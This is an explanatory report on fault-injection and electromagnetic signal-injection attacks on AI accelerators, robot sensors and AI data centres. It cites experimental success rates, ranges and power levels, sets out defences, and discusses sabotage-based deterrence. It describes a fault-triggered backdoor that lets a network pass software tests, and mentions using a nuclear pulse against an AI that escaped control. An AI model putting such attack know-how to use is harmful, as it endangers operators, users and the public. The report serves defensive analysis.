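In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a commercial AI accelerator. The three image classifiers they ran on it labelled between 71% and 78% of 512 images correctly when undisturbed. For each classifier, they delivered 256 single pulses after it had started work and another 256 while the accelerator was idle with the network already loaded. The table gives the percentage of pulses with each outcome.

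| Network | Accelerator at the time of the pulse | No effect | Accuracy changes by 1 to 50 points | Accuracy collapses until reload | Device stops responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | working | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | working | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | working | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
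| VGG-11 | idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

The collapses are the most worrying outcome. Accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the team reloaded the network, yet the accelerator kept returning answers without reporting an error, which is an extreme form of silent data corruption. In some cases the network gave every image the same label. The results for the idle accelerator show that the attacker doesn't need precise timing and that checking the weights only when they are loaded is not enough.

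An owner can't use these rates to judge how likely an attack is to succeed, because the experiments relied on close access to the hardware. Kučerák and colleagues removed the casing, placed the coil less than a millimetre from the chip and chose a sensitive spot after some 16,000 trial pulses. The memory experiment also needed a coil about a millimetre away. Anyone with that much access could cut a cable or swap the memory, and Breier and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods can put a device out of service. An induced fault, however, leaves no physical trace and can look like an ordinary mistake by the AI. This kind of attack would suit a dishonest repairer or somebody with brief, unsupervised access better than a passer-by.

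A prepared attacker could make the mistake less random. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes using faults to activate a backdoor, a flaw hidden in the network itself, on a microcontroller running 8-bit networks. Because the trigger is physical, the network can behave normally in every software test. But the attacker must tamper with the network and also get a coil to the chip.

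Attacks from farther away may be possible. Jiang and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Nishiyama and colleagues caused faults in encryption hardware with an antenna instead of a coil at the surface. Whether the same method would work on an AI accelerator inside a closed case is an open question.

Software can detect the worst faults with little overhead. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that the host computer regularly give the accelerator a reference image with a known answer. A collapsed network gets fewer than 5 images in 100 right, so three or four varied reference images should expose nearly every collapse. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a device when it stops responding, handles hangs. Detecting small errors and errors that affect only one image requires repeating the computation and taking a vote among the results. Separate devices should do the computations, because an accelerator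 with corrupted weights will probably repeat the same error.

### False images

Signal injection usually needs less access than fault injection because a sensor's cable is longer than a wire on a chip and often lies nearer the outside. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* describes tests on cameras of the kind used in small robots. The researchers placed an antenna beside the cable between the image sensor and a small computer and transmitted a few watts. The signal produced noisy dots and coloured stripes in the image from 5 centimetres away but had no visible effect from 20 centimetres.

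The stripes come from lost data. Each pixel in a colour camera measures only red, green or blue, in a repeating pattern, and software calculates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. If interference destroys a row in transit, the software applies the pattern to the wrong pixels and produces a false band across the picture.

Such damage can make object detectors miss a person or vehicle, report one that is not there, or mistake one for the other. The researchers observed these errors in 90 pictures of street scenes. They selected pictures in which at least one of three detectors had made such an error, so the set does not show how often the errors occur. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, performance at some vision tasks fell by more than half.

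Building wiring can extend the range of these attacks. *PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2024; a different Jiang from the survey's) describes feeding false signals into the ground wire that connects wall sockets, which affected cameras and microphones up to 15 metres away. The paper gives the range of earlier wireless attacks as 50 centimetres for cameras and 3 metres for microphones. The ground wire carries some of the signal past the sensor's power-supply filters and into its own wiring.

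The attack produced stripes in the images from all eight analogue security cameras the team tested. With seven of them, it defeated a face detector at least 88% of the time and an object detector at least 93% of the time. The rates for the remaining camera were 60% and 76%. In a driving simulation with a real wheel-speed sensor, a false speed reading made the simulated car leave its route, but for that test the researchers connected their equipment directly to the controller's ground pin. The wiring attack is a serious concern for a fixed camera that shares a circuit with an outdoor socket, but no threat to a robot running on its battery.

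### False distances and movements

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, and a timing error of ten billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes four effects of electromagnetic signals on lidar: wrong distances, the removal of an object's points, the injection of false points in a chosen pattern, and a shutdown that lasts until somebody restarts the unit. If a pedestrian's points are removed, software cannot detect the pedestrian from the lidar data. In the paper's attack scenario, the attacker drives behind the victim with an antenna in the car. Jiang and colleagues count the work among the few radiated attacks that work from more than 6 metres away.

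The short digital link between a drone's motion sensor and its flight controller is especially exposed to attack. The controller needs a steady stream of readings to keep the drone level. A 16-bit reading has 65,536 possible values, and an error in its highest bit changes it by half that range, which the controller may treat as a violent roll. Jiang and colleagues list several attacks on these links, including the one in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, by Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), and class them as disrupting the drone rather than controlling it. An attacker with a transmitter of a few watts would have to be close to a drone to bring it down this way. The microwave weapons that bring drones down from hundreds of metres away are vastly more powerful. Attacks that used a magnetic field against the motors that move control surfaces worked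 from at most 15 centimetres away.

### False touch

The clearest demonstration on a complete robot is *GhostTac* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers, including five built into two commercial robot hands. The attack could falsify the readings of all 15 sensors and put 13 out of service. One hand stayed unresponsive after the signal ended and needed a full restart.

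Touch sensors are vulnerable because their amplifiers rectify the interference into a steady voltage. This voltage looks the same as steady pressure and passes through filters that remove fast signals. The false pressure can be positive or negative, depending on the frequency. On one sensor, the false readings added up to about 173 kilograms.

Wang and colleagues mounted one of the hands on a robot arm and programmed it to adjust its grip by touch. A false increase in pressure made the hand loosen its grip and drop glass bottles. A false decrease made it squeeze harder, which deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. Each kind of attack succeeded in all ten trials. The team could also make the slip-detection software miss a real slip or report a false one. Finally, they made a small neural network that recognises materials by touch misidentify all four materials it had been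 trained on. The network had learned from fewer than 80 samples, so its failure is weak evidence about larger networks.

At the highest power setting, an attack with a compact antenna disabled a hand's palm sensor from up to 40 centimetres away. With a high-gain antenna and an amplifier of up to 50 watts, the attack made the hand squeeze a bottle from 3 metres away. It also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall. Assuming an antenna gain of 5, the field at 3 metres was about 30 V/m at full power, which is a tenth of the field that upset desktop computers in narrowband tests and well under the threshold for HPEM.

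Based on the published numbers, the attack's range with the same equipment should end somewhere between 3.2 and 4.1 metres. Squeezing the bottle took a total error of about 2,240 grams. At 3 metres, the attack produced an error of 426 grams at each of the 6 to 10 sensing points in contact, or about 2,560 to 4,260 grams in total. The error is proportional to the received power, which falls with the square of distance.

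### Defences in the device

Wiring can cancel much of the interference before it reaches a sampler. In a differential link, as in a network cable, the receiver responds only to the difference between two wires, so a field that adds the same voltage U to both has no effect:

(V₁ + U) − (V₂ + U) = V₁ − V₂

Twisting the two wires together helps to equalise the voltage that interference adds to each, but the added voltages never match exactly. If one wire picks up 10 volts and the other 9.5, a difference of half a volt remains. The wiring attack by Jiang, Ji and colleagues relies on such imbalances, and the survey rates this defence as moderately robust. Optical fibre removes the problem for the cable it replaces, but often requires a redesign.

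The survey's rating of shielding as weak, on the grounds that an attacker can overcome it with more power, seems too harsh for small devices. Overcoming 40 dB of shielding takes 10,000 times as much power. An attacker who needed 3 watts would then need 30 kilowatts, which is too much for equipment carried in a rucksack, and one who was already 5 centimetres away can't make up the difference by moving closer. A better objection is that some parts are hard to enclose. Wang and colleagues consider shielding often impractical for touch sensors, whereas a robot's camera cable is easy to cover.

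Error-detecting links protect data on its way between chips. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver discards any message that doesn't match. A 16-bit checksum misses only about one in 65,536 random corruptions. Checksums can't detect a false voltage that enters before the sensor digitises its signal, because the sensor then computes a valid checksum for the false reading. Discarding a corrupted message also leaves a gap in the data. The drone that would have acted on a false rotation now has no new reading of its rotation, though it can use the previous one for a few thousandths of a second.

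Redundant sensors let the software compare readings. They work best if they measure the same thing by different physical means, since one field may affect two identical sensors in the same way. For example, a camera can confirm that a bottle is deforming even when the sensors in the fingers register no pressure. Wang and colleagues point out that this check fails where touch is the main source of information, as in recognising a material or handling something outside the camera's view. Duplicating an image sensor is less practical, because two sensors with millions of pixels never behave quite identically.

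Randomised sampling makes it harder to place a false signal. If a touch sensor scans its lines in an unpredictable order, an attacker can't choose which line to falsify. This should stop the finer GhostTac attacks, such as a false slip that moves across the fingertip. It probably wouldn't stop the grasping attacks, which affected a wide area and needed little targeting. A related method switches the sensor on and off in a secret pattern, so any signal that arrives while the sensor is off must be false.

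Detection in software has the best published test results. Many image sensors have a strip of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to learn what black looks like. These pixels should give nearly the same values whatever the camera sees, so unexpected brightness in them points to interference. The researchers behind *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* compare each reading with a threshold θ. If N(x) is the probability that normal noise stays below *x*, and an attack raises the reading by δ, the chance of escaping notice in *r* rows is

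N(θ − δ)^r

If an attacker has a 90% chance of escaping notice in each row, the chance of escaping notice in all 100 rows is less than 1 in 30,000, assuming the rows are independent.

One version of the method measures how much the black pixels vary. On four sensor models, it had error rates of about 1 to 4% when the threshold was set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common. It takes about a seventh of a millisecond per image on a small computer and needs no new hardware. A neural network did better but took about a thousand times as long.

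The paper overstates its case when it puts the chance of fooling the detector for a full second, or 30 images, at less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. It gets this figure by raising the error rate for one image to the 30th power, which assumes that the images are independent trials. An attacker who finds a signal just below the threshold and holds it there could escape notice in image after image. The researchers also had to imitate the black pixels by covering part of the ordinary image area, because most manufacturers don't give users access to the real ones. They say a leading manufacturer has confirmed that the method is feasible, which is encouraging but does not mean it has been deployed.

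A device that detects an attack must still respond to it. A car that detects interference with its camera can rely on other sensors or pull over, but pulling over achieves the goal of an attacker who only wanted to stop the car. Detection is therefore most valuable where stopping is safe, as it is for most factory robots.

### Untested defences and false comfort

Most proposed defences have much less evidence behind them than the black-pixel method. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues count more than 70 papers on attacks between 2013 and 2025. Many of these papers end with a short list of countermeasures that nobody has built. GhostTac, for example, suggests checking for pressure patterns that no real object would produce, among other measures, but reports no test of this check. Jiang and colleagues argue that such lists make the problem look solved. They attribute the lack of testing to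 the cost of making hardware and an academic culture that rewards a new attack more than a careful trial of a known defence.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that these attacks can succeed against well-designed products. Compatibility engineering balances protection against cost, size and performance, and the tests represent accidental interference. The field from 3 watts at 5 centimetres, roughly 190 V/m, is about 36 dB above the common immunity level of 3 V/m, so a device can pass the test and still fail when somebody holds an antenna against it. An attacker can also search for the frequency and angle at which the device is most vulnerable, which a standard test may not cover. A pass certificate is therefore good evidence that a robot will work next to a mobile-phone mast, but very little evidence that it will withstand a deliberate attack.

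### From the bench to the road

Attack distances measured in the laboratory are hard to apply to moving vehicles, and Jiang and colleagues consider it an open question how much these distances would increase with better amplifiers and antennas. They say distances from different studies are almost impossible to compare because each team used its own equipment. They want researchers to measure the voltage that reaches the circuit so that others can calculate the effect of a different source.

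A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 110 kilometres an hour is about 60 metres behind the car in front. An attack on lidar that works at 6 metres would need a hundred times the effective radiated power to work at that distance. In a traffic jam, 6 metres is an ordinary gap, so the attack would need no extra power.

Moving targets are harder to attack, and more power alone doesn't solve this. Controlling attacks depend on a stable T, which Jiang and colleagues note often restricts them to stationary targets in known positions. Wang and colleagues expect their attack to weaken when the robot moves rapidly, unless the attacker adds a camera and a motorised mount to keep the antenna on target. The attacker may also have little time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a 6-metre stretch of road in 0.4 seconds, during which its camera takes about a dozen images. A driving system that remembers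 objects from earlier images might compensate for a disruption this short, while one that reacts to each image separately might brake.

Real vehicles also differ from test benches in ways that mostly favour the defender. Researchers often leave cables exposed or remove casings, while a car has sheet metal around much of its wiring. One well-known long-range attack confirms that cables matter. Köhler and colleagues (2023) interrupted the charging of electric cars by radio, reportedly from 10 metres away, but a charging car stands still and has a long cable attached to it.

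A hidden transmitter would avoid most of these limits. Wang and colleagues consider placing one under a table near the robot, and Jiang, Ji and colleagues consider attaching one to a car's chassis. If the transmitter travels with its target, it stays a few centimetres away and at the same angle, whatever the speed. Operators can counter this by inspecting vehicles and robots for foreign objects, which is cheaper than any of the electronic defences. Without a hidden transmitter, the published distances are most realistic for machines that stand still or move slowly among strangers, such as security cameras, hospital robots and parked cars.

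## What an attack could do to an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a stationary target, but a stranger can't walk up to its servers with an antenna. The servers sit behind a fence, a wall and usually a metal rack, so an attacker outside needs either a high-power source or a cable that leads in. An attacker could also target the power or cooling systems, because the servers stop if either fails.

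### The exposed parts

Grid electricity passes through transformers and switches, and batteries carry the load during an outage until generators start. The transformers and switches are heavy and hard to disrupt, but they are operated by electronic relays and controllers. In tests by Arduini and colleagues, an electromagnetic field shut down one such relay for about a minute. Batteries can cover that gap if their own controls keep working. An attack that stops many chips at once also strains the power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest model at the time, reports that tens of thousands of chips stopping or starting together can instantly change a site's power draw by tens of megawatts.

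Operators have less time to respond if cooling fails. Suppose that a rack draws 120 kilowatts and holds 100 kilograms of water. If the pumps stop, the water warms by 30 °C in under two minutes, and the chips have to slow down or switch off. The pumps depend on temperature sensors and small controllers, often at the ends of long copper cables. The building management system, which also handles doors and fire alarms, uses similar equipment. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante warns that a hacker who compromised cooling, fire suppression or access control could shut down all the computers. A strong electromagnetic field could disrupt the same controllers.

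The network is only partly exposed. Most of the long links between racks are optical fibre, but many of the short ones inside a rack are copper. The switches and the transceivers at each end of a fibre are also ordinary electronics.

A data centre's size mostly helps the defender. If a source is 100 metres from the near wall of a building 200 metres deep, it is 300 metres from the far wall, where the field is a third as strong as at the near wall, before racks and partitions absorb any of it. A very large cluster is also spread across several buildings. Shared equipment helps the attacker, because disrupting one cooling controller can shut down a hall full of servers that the field itself did not disturb.

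Most data-centre operators leave electromagnetic pulses out of their risk assessments and have no protection against them, according to Davis's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, a report for the Uptime Institute, which advises such operators.

### A margin calculation

The argument that a source outside the fence could halt a large training run has four premises:

1. The source produces a strong field at the outer wall.
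2. Enough of that field gets through the building and the rack.
3. What remains exceeds the immunity of the equipment.
4. The resulting upset stops the whole run.

A defender can combine the first three in one sum. The margin, in decibels, is

margin = immunity + building loss + rack loss − field at the wall

with the immunity and the field both in decibels relative to 1 V/m. A positive margin means that the server should keep working.

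The 1 GW beam from the range formula produces a peak field of about 2,450 V/m at 100 metres. If the building attenuates the field by 15 dB and the rack by another 5 dB, the field falls tenfold to 245 V/m at the server. If the server withstands 300 V/m, as desktop computers did in narrowband tests before 2010, the margin is about 2 dB. This is too small to rely on, since the field can vary by more than that between two shelves of one rack.

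The rack loss should exclude shielding from the server's own case, because the 300 V/m figure comes from tests on complete computers and already accounts for that shielding.

The table changes one value at a time and keeps the others at the middle of their ranges. The ranges do not describe any particular site.

| Quantity | Middle value | Range | Margin at the worse end | Margin at the better end |
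|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from source to wall | 100 m | 30 m to 1 km | −9 dB | +22 dB |
| Building loss | 15 dB | 5 to 30 dB | −8 dB | +17 dB |
| Rack loss | 5 dB | 0 to 20 dB | −3 dB | +17 dB |
| Immunity | 300 V/m | 30 to 3,000 V/m | −18 dB | +22 dB |

The margin ranges from −44 dB with every value at its worst to +72 dB with every value at its best. That is too wide to base a decision on, but the table shows that immunity is the value most worth measuring. The operator knows the distance to the fence, which leaves three unknowns with ranges of 25, 20 and 40 dB. If they are independent, the ranges combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, or 51 dB. Knowing the immunity would reduce this to 32 dB, while knowing the building loss instead would reduce it only to 45 dB.

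The immunity range is a matter of judgement. Its lower end is the weakest result for older desktops, and its upper end assumes that an AI server is ten times as robust as a later desktop. If the range were 100 to 1,000 V/m instead, the building loss would be slightly more important. But immunity is likely to remain the main unknown, because an operator can measure the building loss in a few days with a small transmitter, whereas measuring immunity means exposing very expensive servers to fields that may break them.

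A source with a hundredth of the effective radiated power adds 20 dB to every margin. An ultra-wideband pulse needs a separate calculation. Radasky and Savage advise planning for 10,000 V/m outside a building, which the same 20 dB of losses would cut to 1,000 V/m. Computer-sized equipment is upset at about 2,000 V/m, so the margin is 6 dB.

All these figures are for a single server, and a training run depends on many. Suppose that the beam covers 1,000 servers equally and that their failure curve is as steep as that of the imaginary computer described earlier, with *k* = 6. If they fail independently, the chance that all *N* of them survive is

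P(all survive) = e^(−N·(E/E₀)^k)

The group therefore behaves like one machine whose *E₀* is smaller by a factor of N^(1/k). For 1,000 servers the factor is about 3.2, or 10 dB. Fewer cases in the table then look safe, and the middle case falls from +2 dB to −8 dB. On these assumptions, the beam would probably upset at least one server.

### Why one server can stop thousands

In synchronous training, each accelerator processes its own share of a batch of data. The accelerators then exchange gradients, which the software uses to update the model's weights, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. If one machine drops out, the others wait, and the whole job usually then restarts from its last checkpoint.

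The more links a data centre has, the sooner one of them is likely to fail. If each of *N* links lasts for a mean time *T*, the first failure comes after about *T/N*. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 accelerators whose network links last five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the first link should fail after about 26 minutes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a Meta training run on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused most of the other 419, while switches and cables caused 35 and power supplies caused 3. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

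Unexpected interruptions in the Llama run came every 3.1 hours on average, and those with a confirmed or suspected hardware cause came about every 4 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this run. That figure is too short because it divides the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

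The main recent source is *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta. It reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which is one every 2.6 hours with eight GPUs to a server. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives a failure every 18 minutes. That is almost three times as often as the same rate would predict, so either the number of failures grows faster than the number of GPUs or the two figures measure different things. The table also includes Wan and colleagues' result and the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

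| Training run | Accelerators | Time between interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | – | 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | – | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole job restarts | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, only the affected part restarts | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

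The 44% follows from a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of work in every 18. Reconnecting the machines takes up much of the recovery time. With Meta's customised software, reconnecting takes 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.

### How long a halt would last

A single brief upset is small compared with this record. Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints, so a crash loses 15 minutes of work on average. With 10 minutes for recovery, the total is 25 minutes, or about 42,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. This is expensive, but a cluster that fails every 18 minutes already has 80 interruptions a day without an attacker. The argument's last premise is therefore true if "halt" means only that one upset can stop the run, but misleading if it suggests an outage of days.

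Unlike an ordinary failure, an attack could hit many machines at once. Recovery software assumes that most of the cluster is healthy. Meta keeps a few GPUs in reserve, and Wan and colleagues describe standby machines at ByteDance that run self-checks before they join. Neither company could replace a thousand servers that way. ByteDance also stores backup copies of the training state on other machines in the cluster, chosen so that no expected failure destroys both copies. A field that crashed a whole hall might destroy both, and the operator would then have to return to an older checkpoint in remote storage. Loading it can be slow. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured restarts that read data at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum rate.

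Even so, servers that merely crashed would probably be running again within hours. To halt work for weeks, an attack would have to damage the servers or crash them repeatedly. Damage takes roughly ten times the field needed for a crash, which leaves a margin of about 22 dB for a single server in the middle case of the margin calculation. Repeated crashes can stop progress because a run that needs 10 minutes to recover and 30 more to reach its next checkpoint makes no lasting progress if it crashes more often than every 40 minutes. Frequent checkpoints remove most of this weakness, and Wan and colleagues save one at every step using less than 0.9% of the running time. Repeated attacks also give the operator more chances to notice that the crashes begin on one side of the building.

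Interference too weak to crash anything could still slow a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how a single slow machine can slow thousands of others. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, much longer than a restart. Interference that made a copper link keep resending data would presumably also slow the run for as long as it continued.

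Companies are making training less dependent on any single machine, for reasons unrelated to attacks. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas, each with its own copy of the model and thousands of GPUs in one building. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, which cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Google system that drops the affected group of chips, loses tens of seconds and continues at about 97% of full speed until the group returns. Google also spread the training run over several data centres. A beam aimed at one building would slow such a run, but the other buildings would continue training.

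### Answering users' requests

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is easier to protect than training. Each server needs only a copy of the weights, and no server has to wait for thousands of others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes generation servers as stateless, meaning they keep nothing that a restart would lose, and gives a restart time of under a minute. During a restart, a load balancer can send requests to another hall or another city. Some users would have to repeat a request, and the remaining sites would be busier.

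Inference can move to other sites only if they have spare capacity and the switch-over works. Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise the switch-over. A hospital or an airport that relies on an AI service may not be able to wait an hour, as a training run can. An outage that interrupts inference can therefore do more harm than one of the same length that interrupts training, even though it is easier to avoid.

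### Wrong results without an alarm

Unlike a crash, silent data corruption gives no visible sign, and it is the effect on training that an operator would find hardest to trace. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent it, because a wrong value can arise in the arithmetic itself. Wan and colleagues point out that one wrong gradient can then reach all the machines the next time they exchange gradients.

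In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they silently corrupted data. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one. During pre-training, the loss, the measure of error that engineers watch, looked the same on both, but the weights drifted apart. The corruption never changed the gradient by more than 5.1% at any step. When the team adapted an existing model to question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy server's. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of one task, and the resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly.

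Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, as Breier and colleagues had found for stored weights. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, mostly faded, but errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did lasting harm. Recomputing the latest training step after a warning sign was enough to limit the harm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found however that forward errors in one part of the attention mechanism also cause lasting deviations. Both teams used small models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

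Such errors are already routine in large clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which would be about one every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs. All 18 came from permanent faults in particular GPUs, and most triggered no alarm in the training software. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to more than 10 million.

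None of these studies used electromagnetic fields, so it is unknown whether a field could corrupt a training run without crashing it. Many of the errors a field caused would crash a program or produce obviously impossible numbers. An attacker outside the building could hardly plant a particular behaviour in a model, because a field that reaches a thousand servers disturbs them more or less at random. The more realistic danger is that the operator trusts and builds on a corrupted checkpoint.

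Such an attack would also defeat some of the usual methods of diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues find a defective GPU by replaying the same computation until the error recurs. An error caused by a passing field wouldn't recur, and engineers might spend weeks looking for a software bug. A check during the run would be more likely to catch the error. Lei and colleagues' system looks for suspicious results, repeats the calculation later and compares the two, which reduces speed by 0.86%. The comparison would reveal an error from a passing disturbance even on a healthy chip, provided that the system's quick first check had flagged the result.

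### Drones and other means

Attackers have simpler ways to stop a data centre, such as drone strikes. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, caused structural damage. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) describes the strikes as retaliation for the attack on Iran. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* links the resulting outages to a two-day closure of the UAE stock market and to stranded passengers in Dubai and Kuwait. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the sites were still offline six months later, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some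 customers' data was permanently lost.

UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports that data centres in Tehran with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards also came under US and Israeli attack. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) also reports attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

The Amazon sites were cloud facilities, and none of these accounts describes the loss of a large training run, but they are still useful for comparing explosive drones with microwave sources. An attacker can launch an explosive drone from far away without knowing the immunity of the servers, then see the damage in satellite pictures. An attacker with a microwave source has to bring it within about a kilometre, can't see whether it worked and may cause a delay of under half an hour. Mounting the source on a missile,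 as in the CHAMP test, solves the problem of distance, but anyone who can fly a missile over the building could also hit it with an explosive warhead.

An electromagnetic attack suits an attacker who wants to avoid an open act of war, because it needn't kill anyone, it leaves no crater, and the victim may mistake it for a fault. Malicious software has the same advantages, and the attacker doesn't have to be nearby. A microwave source therefore makes most sense against a facility whose networks the attacker can't enter but whose fence is close to a public road. Fences and vehicle barriers, which Jones lists among the usual precautions against car bombs, also keep a van carrying a microwave source at a distance.

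### Sabotage as deterrence

One prominent theory holds that governments will want to disable each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state on the verge of AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Since sabotage is relatively easy, each state should expect it and hold back its own project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

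"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with weights or making GPUs fail more often. The later steps are, in order, open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. The paper favours cyberattacks over physical ones, partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the interference.

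The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't mention electromagnetic attack. An earlier passage lists "exotic EMP devices" among the superweapons that advanced AI might help a state build, but it doesn't discuss using them to stop an AI project. Anyone who cites the paper as a case for microwave attacks on data centres is making their own inference.

The threat of a microwave attack would be a poor deterrent, although such an attack could disable machines without killing anybody. That would place it somewhere between a cyberattack and a missile strike in severity. A threat restrains a rival only if the rival believes it would work, and the margin calculation shows that neither side could know much about that without testing the equipment. The attacker would also need to keep a source near a guarded site in the rival's territory, perhaps for days, to do more than make the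 project lose a few checkpoints.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI data centres far from cities to spare civilians. A remote site with a wide perimeter would also be harder to reach with a microwave source. They warn against fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals couldn't disable them, because the owner might then be tempted to race ahead. Electromagnetic shielding should hardly count as that kind of fortification, since the facility would remain just as vulnerable to missiles, hackers and insiders.

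The strikes of 2026 support part of the theory, because they show that states will attack data centres. But they happened during an existing war, and none of the reports suggests that they were meant to stop a rival from building a more powerful AI.

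## The high-altitude nuclear pulse

An attacker has to bring a microwave source within about a kilometre of a data centre to stop it. A nuclear explosion 75 kilometres up exposes everything within almost 1,000 kilometres to its pulse, although no blast or nuclear radiation reaches the ground. Because of this reach, the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) threatens whole power grids, and some people have suggested using it to destroy an AI that has escaped human control.

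### How one explosion makes three pulses

E1, the fast first part of the pulse, begins with gamma rays, which carry about 0.1% of the explosion's energy. The downward gamma rays meet little air until about 40 kilometres above the ground. Between there and about 20 kilometres, they knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons at first move away from the explosion, but the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths sideways. This sideways motion forms a current that radiates like the current in a broadcasting antenna.

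The gamma rays and the radio wave both travel at the speed of light, so each layer of air adds to the wave from the layers above as it passes through, producing a single short, strong pulse. Savage and colleagues note that a 1957 estimate by the physicist Hans Bethe left out the bending and predicted far too weak a field. The theory now accepted dates from the mid-1960s, after the US and the Soviet Union had stopped testing above ground.

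The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard E1 waveform is

E(t) = 65,000 × (e^(−t/25) − e^(−t/1.67))

with *t* in nanoseconds and *E* in V/m. The field reaches 50,000 V/m after about 5 nanoseconds and stays above half that value for 23 nanoseconds. At the peak the power density is 6.6 million W/m², but the whole pulse delivers only about 0.115 joules to each square metre. By Savage and colleagues' calculation, a 10-kilowatt FM radio station delivers as much in three minutes to a listener a mile away.

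E2 comes from scattered gamma rays and from gamma rays produced when the explosion's neutrons hit air. Its field is only about 100 V/m. EPRI (2019) compares it to a nearby lightning strike and expects it to have no effect on the transmission system.

E3 arises when the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field and hot debris then rises through it. These slow changes induce an electric field of tens of volts per kilometre at the ground. In a field of 20 volts per kilometre, a transmission line 100 kilometres long picks up 2,000 volts, which drives a nearly steady current through the grounded transformers at its ends. Transformers are built for alternating current, and a steady current magnetises the iron core to its limit during part of each cycle. EPRI explains that the transformer then overheats, distorts the current and absorbs more reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its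 voltage.

| Part | Duration | Peak field | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | up to about 1 microsecond | 50,000 V/m | electronics with long cables; insulators on local power lines |
| E2 | about 1 microsecond to 1 second | 100 V/m | equipment without lightning protection |
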